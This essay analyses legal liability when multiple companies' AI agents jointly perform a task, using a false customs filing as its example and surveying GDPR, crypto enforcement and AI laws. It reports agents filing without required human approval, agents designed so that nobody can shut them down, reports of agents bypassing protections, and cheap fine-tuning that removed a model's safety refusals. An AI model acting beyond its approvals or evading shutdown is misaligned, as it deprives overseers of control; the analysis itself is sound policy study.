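B could establish A's location in the same way that it works out its taxes, since A's details are all French and A has no obvious reason to hide them. But D's customer is B, or possibly B's software, and D may never learn that A exists. If a regulator applies the customer test to D's sale, the evidence points to B's home in the United States. It points to France only if the regulator looks past B to A, the company that wanted the paperwork. Tax rules usually examine one sale at a time, which is adequate for collecting money at each stage but awkward for locating a breach at the end of a chain.

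Neither A's nor B's details place anything in Japan, where the danger is. *Williams* suggests a better way to locate the conduct there. The judges identified the event that had legal consequences, the matching of two orders, and then asked which machines had carried it out, instead of counting Binance's servers. For a rule about filing, the equivalent event is Japan's customs system accepting the declaration. The Japanese government controls that computer, and no cloud provider's routing software can move it to Singapore. Server location could therefore be quite a dependable test if the rule refers to the system that receives an agent's output rather than the machines that produced it.

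The idea works less well for agents that don't deal with an official system. An agent that sends fraudulent messages to private individuals has no single point of acceptance. The recipients may read their email in one country through a server in another, so the regulator faces the Dublin problem again.

### When no place is the right one

The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, has considered whether some disputes have no natural location. It was mainly concerned with crypto-tokens recorded on ledgers that computers in many countries maintain together. Its *Digital assets and (electronic) trade documents in private international law* (2025) uses the word "omniterritorial" for things connected with many countries at once, when no country has a clearly better claim than the others.

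When courts in England and Wales decide which country's law applies to a private dispute, they usually assume that every legal issue has a natural "seat" in one legal system. The Law Commission traces this approach to the nineteenth-century German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny. It provisionally proposed that where decentralisation is so extreme that the assumption fails, courts should stop looking for a single applicable law and instead seek a just outcome, taking account of factors such as the parties' legitimate expectations. It also proposed letting courts order disclosure of information at the start of an investigation, which could help a claimant who doesn't yet know whom to sue or where.

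These are still proposals. The consultation closed in September 2025, and the Law Commission had planned to publish its recommendations early in 2026. In June 2026 its project page, *Digital assets and electronic trade documents in private international law*, still listed the final report as in preparation.

The shipping task probably wouldn't qualify, because it has several plausible places rather than none. Each country involved has an identifiable connection with the task, and A, B, C and D are all companies that can be found. The approach would also work poorly for a regulator. A judge in a private dispute can weigh what two parties expected and divide a loss between them fairly, but a regulator who wants to fine D has to show that a particular rule applied to D when its agent filed the declaration, and D should have been able to find out about that rule beforehand. The answer in the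 *Williams* footnote, that more than one country's law may apply, is cruder but gives a regulator something to enforce.

A closer match would be a customs agent that nobody operates as a business, such as open-source software running on a shared network of computers and paid in crypto tokens. D would have no billing address, no home country and perhaps no legal existence. Japan could still locate the filing at its own customs computer, but it would have nobody to send the fine to.

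## Responsibility when no single party controls the whole

Ownerless software is the extreme case. In the shipping example, a regulator can find every company, but the single-actor rule doesn't apply because it requires one company to have run the whole task, and none did. A legislature could instead make each party responsible for its own part, or make all of them responsible for the whole.

Suppose three companies cause €90,000 of damage in equal shares, and one goes bankrupt. If each is liable only for its own share, the victim collects €60,000. Under joint and several liability, each is liable for the whole amount, so the victim can collect the full €90,000 from either solvent company, which can then try to recover a share from the other. Regulators more often fine each company for its own breach, so they mainly need to determine how much of the task each company's breach covers.

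American patent law holds all parties liable for the whole infringement only when they form a joint enterprise, in which each has an equal say. European data law applies shared responsibility much more broadly.

### The website and the button

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. When several parties decide this together, the law calls them joint controllers.

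*Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) concerned a German education company with a fan page on Facebook. Bird & Bird's *What is next after the ECJ ruling on “Joint Control”* recounts that Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company only anonymous statistics about them. A regional data authority ordered the company to close the page because nobody had told visitors about the cookies. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the company was jointly responsible, even without access to the data, because it had set up the page and chosen criteria for the statistics. The judges thought its responsibility was greater towards visitors without a Facebook account, since opening the page was enough to start the processing, according to the blog EU Law Analysis (2018).

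The judges added that joint responsibility need not be equal, but didn't explain how to divide it. The CJEU gave a clearer answer in *Fashion ID* (2019). Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button made each visitor's browser send personal data to Facebook, whether or not the visitor clicked it or had a Facebook account. A German consumer association sued the shop, which argued that it had no influence over what the browser sent or what Facebook did with it.

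The judges divided the processing into operations and asked who had decided the purpose and means of each:

- **Collecting the data and sending it to Facebook.** Fashion ID was a joint controller. It had embedded the button knowing what the button did, the transfer would not have happened otherwise, and both companies gained commercially.
- **Whatever Facebook did with the data afterwards.** Fashion ID was not a controller, because it decided neither the purpose nor the means.

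Fashion ID also had to inform visitors and obtain their consent, but only for the operations it helped decide. The court gave the shop this duty because a visit to its page started the processing, and consent given only to a company involved later would come too late to protect them. The same argument would support making the company that starts an agent task obtain the human approval.

Data law can divide duties among several parties without dividing the victim's claim for compensation. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, when several controllers are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable to the victim for all of it and can then claim from the others. The victim therefore doesn't have to work out each controller's share before being paid.

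### How far joint control now extends

The CJEU's *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024) concerned an advertising industry body that wrote rules for recording internet users' consent choices. The court held that such a body can be a joint controller without direct access to the personal data its members process, if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so helps decide the purposes and means. Its responsibility doesn't automatically extend to what websites and other companies later do with those choices for targeted advertising.

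This could matter to organisations that write the standards agents use. The rules in *IAB Europe* covered how members stored and shared consent data, as well as technical formats. A body that only publishes a message format, and has no say in why anyone sends a message, is much less likely to be held responsible. A marketplace that sets binding conditions for listed agents and earns money from their work is more at risk of it.

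The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), known as *Russmedia*, extended an online marketplace's responsibility to content posted by a stranger. An unidentified person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely said a woman offered sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. The judges held that the marketplace was a controller, since the advertisement reached the public only through its site. It had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person concerned or had that person's explicit consent. It could not rely on the EU's liability exemption for hosting services.

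According to Orrick's *Are Operators of Online Marketplaces Responsible for User Content Under the GDPR?* (2025), the CJEU held in *Russmedia* that the marketplace and the anonymous advertiser were joint controllers, relying partly on terms that let the marketplace use the content for its own purposes. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* treats the ruling as less novel, describing it as a combination of established principles. The practical change is still large, because *Russmedia* makes a company answer for somebody it can't identify, whereas the company in *Fashion ID* had chosen the partner it answered for.

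If a necessary contribution to the result were enough to make a party responsible, almost everyone in a chain would be. Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the judges in *Fashion ID*, doubted that making everyone responsible would improve protection. Limiting each party's responsibility to the operations it helps decide partly addresses this, but *Russmedia* shows that the limit can change.

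### Who answers for the false declaration under joint control?

If the approval rule bound everyone who "alone or jointly" decides the purpose and means of a filing, D would be responsible for filing the declaration. B would be responsible for at least the handover, because it built an orchestrator that passes customs work to outside agents and earns money from doing so.

B's responsibility would probably also extend to the filing. D filed the declaration to get paperwork done for B's orchestrator, whereas Facebook's later use of the data in *Fashion ID* served Facebook's own ends. B's strongest reply is that it had no part in deciding how D filed. A court that followed *Fashion ID* might answer that B helped decide the means by choosing to rely on outside agents. B's ignorance of D would not help it much, since the marketplace in *Russmedia* didn't know its advertiser either.

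A wanted the shipment declared, so it shared the purpose, but it had much less influence over the means. The judges in *Wirtschaftsakademie* accepted that merely using a social network doesn't make someone a joint controller, and A could argue that it merely used a shipping service. C supplied text predictions and had no interest in customs, so it would probably not be responsible.

B is therefore worse off than under the direction-or-control test, where it probably would not be responsible for D's filing. The difference comes from the wording of the GDPR and the court's aim of protecting people as fully as possible, so a safety regulator could not assume the same result under a statute that simply forbids "filing".

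Article 26 of the GDPR requires joint controllers to agree on who does what. In practice, B and D have no such agreement, because their software arranged the job mid-task. A German court asked the CJEU in April 2026 whether joint controllers must publish the essence of their agreement online, according to PPC Land's *German court asks CJEU must platforms publish GDPR joint controller details* (2026).

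### When regulators met organisations without a head

The European cases all involved at least one established company. Cryptocurrency regulators have dealt with systems whose creators tried to remove any such company, sometimes hoping this would leave nobody to pursue.

The company bZeroX ran software for leveraged cryptocurrency trading without registering with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator. In 2021 its founders handed control of the software to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), later named Ooki DAO, in which holders of a digital token vote on changes. In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO, delivering the court papers through the website's help chat and an online forum.

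In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, a federal judge in California held that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. Under Californian law, a group is such an association if its members share a purpose, they act under a common name, and fairness requires treating them as a single body. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and registering, and ordered its website shut down.

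The CFTC counted token holders as members if they had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing that this punished people for taking part in governance and had no proper basis in the statute. The court entered judgment by default, so it did not test the CFTC's case on the merits or decide what an individual voter owed.

*Ooki DAO* offers little help against A, B, C and D because they have no common name, no shared decisions and no members. The case would be more useful against a group that votes on how a shared customs agent behaves.

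Tornado Cash pools cryptocurrency from many users to hide who sent what to whom. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, and several users sued. Some of its smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain) were immutable, meaning that nobody, including their authors, could change or remove them. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the sanctions statute lets the Treasury block property, and that these immutable contracts were not property because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. The judges left it to Congress to change the statute. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

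The ruling was about the meaning of "property", so it doesn't protect people who write or launch software that nobody can change. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Tornado Cash co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another co-founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and he asked the judge to set the verdict aside.

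### Defining control in advance

In 2019 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) explained which cryptocurrency businesses count as money transmitters, which must register and check for money laundering. For wallet providers, this depended on who owned the funds, where they were stored, whether the owner dealt directly with the payment system, and whether the provider had "total independent control" over the funds. A provider that held customers' funds and moved them on request was a money transmitter, but one that supplied a second security key, which could not move funds without the customer's key, was not.

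This test is clear, and a developer can apply it before launching a product. But if two companies each hold half the control, neither has total independent control, and splitting tasks would often produce that result. D alone controlled the submission of the declaration, so a test like FinCEN's would identify D. If the filing had needed electronic approval from both B and D, and both had approved it automatically, the test might identify neither.

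The judge in Storm's case ruled before trial that the criminal statute on unlicensed money transmission did not require control over the funds. Software developers then asked Congress for protection. In January 2026 Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which would stop regulators from treating developers as money transmitters if the developers have neither the legal right nor the ability to move users' assets without someone else's approval.

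A broader bill, the CLARITY Act, passed the House of Representatives in July 2025. It defines a "mature" blockchain system as one that is not controlled by any person or group under common control. Its tests include whether anyone can change the system alone or direct 20% or more of its votes. The Senate was still drafting its own version in early 2026, so the wording could change. Both bills relieve people of duties when nobody has control. A legislature that copied these definitions into a safety law would need to add who must act in that case, or developers would have a reason to give control away.

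### Agents that nobody can switch off

Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that some AI agents escape this approach. They distinguish an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a responsible person, from an incapacitation gap, where the person is known but cannot stop the system. Tornado Cash illustrates the second gap, because its software kept running after Pertsev was sentenced.

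Their main example is Spore.fun, a platform on which AI agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens, pay for their own computing and create new agents. The agents have produced five generations of offspring. They run inside sealed areas of computer chips that even the machine's owner cannot inspect, and the people who launched them cannot read their processes, seize their funds or shut them down. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) add that responsibility for such agents spreads across designers, infrastructure providers, the people who govern the protocols and those who invest in them.

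A regulator could pursue anyone on that list. A legislature can impose a duty on people who launch an agent knowing that nobody will be able to stop it. Regulators can also act on the businesses around the software. Hu and Rong report that sanctions on Tornado Cash sharply reduced its use because intermediaries complied, even though the software stayed in place. They propose building limits into the underlying protocols, but somebody would still have to instruct the protocols' developers.

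Harm is harder to address when nobody connected with the agent could have prevented it after launch. A fine might deter the next launch, but it would not stop the agent already running. Japan could refuse filings from a customs agent of this kind, which would be more useful than finding its author.

### The accountability horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) set out to prove that, above a certain level of AI autonomy, no method of dividing responsibility for an outcome among the individual humans and AI agents involved can meet four basic conditions.

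| Premise | What it requires | How the law can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Nobody has a share without having causally affected the outcome | An employer can answer for an employee's negligence without having contributed to the accident |
| Foreseeability bound | Nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and did | Strict liability often applies without proof that anyone foresaw the harm |
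| Non-vacuity | At least one share is more than trivial | The law generally wants this too |
| Completeness | The shares add up to exactly 1 | Several parties can each be liable for the whole, and a regulator can fine each separately |

The theorem also requires a feedback loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent, so that each affects what the others do. Tibebu and Shemtaga score every AI agent in the loop on two scales from 0 to 1. The first measures how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the second how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply each agent's two scores and call the lowest product in the loop Λ.

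The argument then has three steps:

1. The more autonomous the agents, the less anyone in the loop can foresee. Nobody can foresee a result produced by the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ.
2. By the foreseeability bound, nobody's share can exceed 1 − Λ either. If the smallest such loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n* × (1 − Λ).
3. Completeness requires the total to be 1. This is impossible when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the threshold they call the accountability horizon.

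For a loop of three, the horizon is about 0.667. In their example of a trading firm, Λ is 0.621, so the shares can add up to as much as 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which makes a full allocation possible. If autonomy rises until Λ is 0.70, the maximum is 3 × 0.30 = 0.90, and at least a tenth of the responsibility can't be assigned to anyone. They argue that better audits can't fix this unless the audits also make the agents less autonomous.

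The paper's three original examples, a hospital, a trading firm and a government office, all fall on the safe side of the line. Only a version of the trading firm with more autonomy crosses it. Simulations of 3,000 systems check that the model behaves consistently, but the paper acknowledges that they do not show whether it describes real deployments.

The foreseeability bound departs further from ordinary law than any other premise. If a driver reads messages at the wheel and hits a cyclist, the chance of a crash on that trip may have been one in ten thousand. Taken literally, the premise limits the driver's share of responsibility to 0.01%, although no AI is involved. A court would hold the driver fully liable, because it asks whether a careful person would have guarded against the risk, however small the chance on one trip. The theorem avoids this result below the horizon only by assuming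 that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1.

The model also allocates responsibility too broadly, because it lets software carry shares. In the hospital example, a "complete" allocation gives some responsibility to the diagnostic and treatment programs, neither of which can pay a fine.

Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that their impossibility result no longer holds if it is enough for the group to have caused the outcome, and they cite joint and several liability as a precedent for spreading responsibility. The result therefore counts against blaming individuals in proportion to what each could predict. This is a serious problem for criminal punishment, where personal fault matters most, but a much smaller one for a regulator enforcing a duty to obtain approval.

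The theorem doesn't apply to the shipping task because the work moved in one direction, from A's instruction to the customs system, with no human in any loop. If a clerk at A had provided the missing safeguard by reviewing drafts and sending corrections back through the orchestrator to D's agent, the task would have had a loop of three. But the clerk's approval would also have reduced the agents' autonomy, so the loop would probably have stayed below the horizon.

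### Holding a group responsible without finding a culprit

Company law has long dealt with harm that no single employee intended or understood. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, compares the problem of AI agents to that of assigning responsibility to a corporation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents, like people in companies, may form groups that do things no member could do alone.

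In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The court allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew, so the bank could be convicted even if no single employee had all the facts. Other American courts have been reluctant to extend this reasoning to proof of intent.

The CJEU reached a similar position on fines in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023). A Berlin regulator had fined a property company for keeping tenants' data too long. The court held that a regulator can fine a company without first attributing the breach to an identified person, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. Its managers need not have known about the breach.

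In the shipping task, B therefore cannot excuse itself on the ground that no employee chose D, because a regulator can examine whether B as a company was negligent in letting its orchestrator use unvetted agents. But the company-law reply only works within a company, which has assets, a legal identity and managers who can change how it operates, while A, B, C and D as a group have none of these.

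Under Burgess's own rule, each party answers separately for what it chooses to accept and do, and an agent's owner ultimately answers for the agent. B would answer for relying on D, and D for filing without approval. His principle that responsibility lies downstream, with whoever accepts a result, works less well at the end of the chain. It would put part of the blame on Japan's customs system for accepting a false declaration, which is strange because the system was deceived.

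British bribery law offers a way to hold one company liable for failing to prevent another's misconduct without treating the two as one. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone performing services on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors do not have to show that the company directed the bribe or knew about it. A similar offence for fraud has applied to large organisations since September 2025.

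A legislature writing safety rules could copy this structure. B would breach the rule if any agent performing services on its behalf filed without human approval, unless B had taken adequate steps to prevent it. Vetting agents and requiring approval would then be B's defence, whereas under the direction-or-control test the same precautions could make B responsible. The legislature would still have to decide how far down a chain a company must check, and whether A needed procedures too, since D's filing ultimately served A. B would also need records from each handover to prove what it had done.

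Such a rule would also cover an ownerless customs agent. Japan might have nobody to fine for running the agent, but B would still have to explain why its orchestrator gave the job to software that nobody could correct.

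## Whether a control test can identify who must obey AI safety rules

A legislature that creates a failure-to-prevent offence must still decide which company has the duty to prevent the harm. Lawmakers writing AI rules have mostly named roles in advance, such as the company that develops or uses a system. A control test would instead put the duty on whichever party sets the terms on which the others take part. The *Akamai* test is one example, but courts apply it to steps that somebody has already taken. A safety regulator needs a version that companies can apply to themselves before an agent files anything.

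### Provider and deployer in the EU

The EU AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers, and the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A general-purpose model, like the one C supplies in the shipping example, can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products.

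Both roles attach to a particular system, so a task that passes through several systems has several providers, and nobody is the provider of the whole chain. The Act also does not define "agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act depends on dividing responsibility among clearly separate roles, and that this division becomes "brittle" when systems act and adapt on their own.

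Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are products, or safety components of products, that listed EU safety laws already cover, and systems intended for use in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education, recruitment or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk.

The provider's role can pass to somebody else. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026, under which another party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

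1. puts its own name or trademark on the system;
2. makes a "substantial modification" to it, and it remains high-risk;
3. changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

If a retailer buys a general writing assistant and sets it to rank job applicants, the retailer becomes the provider of a recruitment system, and the company that sold the assistant stops being the provider of that system. The seller must still supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the retailer access for testing. But it has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its product into a high-risk system. A seller can do that with one sentence in its terms, and a customer who ignores the sentence takes on a provider's duties without the documents needed to fulfil them.

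Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. This rule suits a manufacturer that chooses its suppliers over several months, but it fits badly when software finds a supplier in the middle of a task. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, says more generally that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles.

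### The developer in California and New York

Two American states regulate the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which its legislature amended to match California's approach more closely, uses much the same definition.

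It is fairly easy to tell who is covered, because the definition depends on a fact about training, not on control over anyone else. In the shipping example, these laws could apply to C if its model is large enough, but they don't require anyone to approve a customs filing.

California's AB 316 covers many more companies but restricts each one less. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was partly at fault. When agents from three companies interact, AB 316 prevents all three from using the autonomy defense but, as Srinivasan observes, doesn't determine which of them is liable. It would also do little to help a regulator fine D over a missing approval before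 anyone has been harmed.

### The business that uses the agent in Britain

British regulators have mostly applied existing law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, warns businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that if an AI agent does something illegal, "you will be responsible". According to Cooley (2026), "you" is the business that deploys the agent, not the company that designed or trained the model. SCL's *When AI Acts* adds that the business can't avoid responsibility by shifting the risk to its supplier in a contract, and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

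On October 30, 2026, the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement through their shared body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's announcement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), describes the statement as covering personal AI agents, how existing legal frameworks apply to them and what each regulator is already doing. On November 16, the four regulators sent ministers a letter that, according to the DRCF (2026), sets out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market.

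The CMA's approach is hard to apply to personal agents. A hotel that uses an agent to answer customers is the responsible business, but when a private individual uses an agent to book the hotel, there may be no business deploying it. The EU definition has a similar limit, because a person who uses an agent in private life is not a deployer. In both systems, the most obvious party for a regulator to approach is then the company that put the agent on the market.

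The UK's data protection regulator has also questioned the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about reports of agents bypassing protections and reaching external systems (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). One of its directors said that the autonomy of agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator has not found anyone in breach.

### Which of these duties apply in December 2026

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU dates below come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

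| Rule | Who has to comply | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Model's provider | Since August 2, 2025 (fines under the Act's specific article for these providers since August 2, 2026) |
| EU transparency duties | Providers and deployers of certain systems | Since August 2, 2026 |
| EU high-risk rules, including Article 25 | Providers, deployers and suppliers | From December 2, 2027, for the eight areas and August 2, 2028, for regulated products |
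| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | From January 1, 2027 |
| AB 316 | Defendants who developed, modified or used the AI | Since January 1, 2026 |
| UK consumer law | The business using the agent | Now |

In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so only a court or Congress can stop California and New York from enforcing theirs.

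The approval and logging rule in the shipping example resembles the EU's human oversight and record-keeping requirements for high-risk systems, which EU regulators can't yet enforce. The Commission was still writing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), so companies don't know exactly how the Commission will interpret Article 25.

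### The argument for a control test

Naming roles in advance works well when everybody can see which company plays which role. The case for a control test is that it could follow the task when the roles are unclear. It has four premises:

1. In a task that several companies carry out, some party sets the terms on which the others take part.
2. That party can prevent the violation.
3. A regulator can identify that party.
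4. Making that party liable will change how it behaves.

If these are all true, a legislature has a good reason to put the duty there. This reasoning resembles the idea in the economics of accidents that the law should place the cost of a harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply.

The outcome of a control test depends largely on whether "control" means power that a company has used or power that it has. Under the *Akamai* test, a court examines what the company did, so B lowers its legal risk by imposing no conditions on D. A legislature can remove this perverse incentive by asking whether the company *could have* imposed the condition. B would then gain no legal advantage by letting its orchestrator hand work to any available agent.

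### An orchestrator that chooses its own sub-agents

B never chose D, but it decided how its orchestrator would choose. It could have limited the software to a list of vetted agents, or allowed any agent whose published card mentions customs. Similarly, when a hotel's booking system sends surplus guests to any hotel nearby, somebody set that rule even though nobody at the hotel picked where a particular guest would sleep. So the premise that a party sets the terms mostly holds when software makes the selection.

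A control test is less reliable when agents meet in an open environment, because company D sets terms too. D decides what its service costs, what data it accepts and whether it files forms or only prepares them. D's agent could also pass part of the work to a fifth company's agent, and D would then orchestrate that part. Control is more accurately described as control over each handover than over the task. The company that hands work on can decide who is eligible to receive it, so a chain of four handovers can have four controllers.

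B can prevent some violations much more easily than others. A missing approval is a procedural failure, so B can guard against it by building its orchestrator to use only customs agents that return a draft and wait for approval. The A2A protocol already has a status for a task that is waiting for more input, so this wouldn't need new technology. B can't see inside D's system, and D's agent might file without waiting. But B could test the agent with dummy shipments and stop using it after the first failure.

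False contents are harder to prevent, because the mistake may come from an agent's judgement. Gardhouse and colleagues describe Anthropic's experiments in which a Claude model ran a vending machine. The first attempt lost money, but with newer models and better oversight the agent did substantially better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 with different users at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A company can install an approval step with more confidence than it can promise good judgement in every setting, so a control test suits rules about approvals, permissions and records better than rules about results.

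B is easy to identify, since A pays it and B sells the service under its own name. Liability would probably change B's behaviour, because B can alter the default settings for every customer at once. But B would probably approve only a few large, well-known agents, which would shut out smaller suppliers that are just as careful. That might be acceptable for dangerous goods, but it would be hard to justify for restaurant bookings.

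The EU's roles handle automatic selection less smoothly. A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If B planned for its orchestrator to bring in outside agents, adding a new agent is arguably not a modification, and B remains the provider. If B didn't plan for it, the modification is attributed to whoever made the change, but no person made it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* puts more weight on compiling an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. B can't list in advance the names of partners that its orchestrator finds as it works, but it could list the conditions they must meet. The paper also concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently comply with the Act.

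### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer can set terms in a licence, but it mostly loses the ability to prevent violations once it publishes, because it can't watch what happens on other people's computers or take the model back.

Whoever runs the model then has control. If that is an established company, a regulator can treat it like any other business that uses an agent. If it is an individual or an anonymous group, the control test still identifies the right party, but the regulator may be unable to find them, and a fine may have little effect on someone with no assets.

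Before publication, though, the developer alone decides how to train the model, what to test and whether to publish the weights. A rule about those choices could bind the developer even if it doesn't control later use. SB 53 works roughly this way.

It is harder to identify who must obey the rules when someone modifies a model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses the Commission's guidelines, under which a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

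Computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed most of that model's refusals for less than $200. Someone who does this alters the part of the model a safety regulator cares about but stays far below the one-third threshold. A control test would work better here, since that person alone decided to remove the safeguard.

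### Control that companies divide by contract

Since November 4, 2026, xAI's Grok Bot has been able to make phone calls for users in the United States. According to *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, on the German law blog Digitalisierung & Recht, xAI's terms make the user the "caller of record" and solely responsible for the call. They also require the agent to identify itself as a virtual assistant acting for the customer.

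A clause that makes users solely responsible allocates blame but does not change who has practical control. The user can decide whom to call and why, but xAI decides how the software behaves during the call. A company that can require every user to accept such a clause is also setting the terms on which users take part, so a court applying a control test might fairly treat the clause as evidence against the company.

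Companies could divide the functions among themselves. Suppose one company writes the orchestrator's software, another runs it, and a third maintains the list of agents it may use. Under their contracts, none of them directs anyone else. A regulator that must find a party with complete control, as under the American guidance on cryptocurrency wallets, would find none.

A rule based on the power to *prevent* gives the opposite result. The software company could have built in an approval step, the operator could have switched one on, and the third company could have removed agents that file without approval. Any one of them could have stopped the false declaration, so all three have a duty. Under this rule, dividing control makes more companies responsible, which removes much of the reason to divide it.

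Many other companies could also have stopped the filing, so a legislature would need to limit the test. C could have cut off B's access to its model, as could the cloud provider or the internet provider. A reasonable limit is to bind only a party that could have added the missing safeguard without shutting down the service for everyone. C couldn't do that, because a request to plan a customs filing looks much like any other request for text, and C doesn't know what will happen afterwards. The limit would still produce disputes. For example, a cloud company that offers ready-made approval tools is harder to classify than one that only rents out computing power.

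### Other ways to choose the responsible company

Srinivasan suggests that legislators could adopt a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible. She lists this option alongside joint and several liability and liability in proportion to fault. A claimant would then not have to reconstruct the whole chain, because the developer would have to show that somebody else was to blame.

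She also explains why existing product law makes this necessary. Under the component parts doctrine, courts distinguish the company that assembles a product from the suppliers of its parts. This distinction is hard to apply when software assembles the product during the task and no one specified the parts.

The presumption is close to a control test that assumes in advance that the developer had control. Its weakness is that the developer may not have had most of the control. If B had licensed its orchestrator to A, and A had run it with its own list of approved agents, B would be the developer but A would have had most of the control. Regulators also have less freedom than private claimants to shift the burden of proof when they impose punitive fines. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted presumptions against the accused in criminal cases, but only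 within reasonable limits. A presumption that B can rebut by showing its vetting process has a good chance of falling within those limits.

Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg propose regulating the orchestration layer, the part of the system that divides a task and sends the pieces to other agents. A regulator could then require an approval step or a log at that layer before anything goes wrong. An advantage over a presumption is that companies would know what to build. The proposal is harder to apply when each agent hands work to the next and there is no recognisable orchestration layer. The duty would then have to apply to every company that passes work on, including D if its agent used another.

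The British approach places responsibility first on the deploying business. This needs no new statute, and the business knows its own customers and can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't give assurances. That may be enough for large companies with bargaining power. It works less well for a small exporter like A, which can't inspect B's system or negotiate B's terms, and it leaves nobody to hold responsible when a private individual uses a personal agent.

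Others would include the model developer. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps remain in liability for agentic AI, especially for model developers. There are few such companies, and one improvement to a model can make thousands of agents safer. But the developer usually doesn't know what an agent is doing or which local rule applies to it. A control test would therefore support duties on training, testing and known dangerous capabilities, but not a duty to make sure that someone in France approves a customs form.

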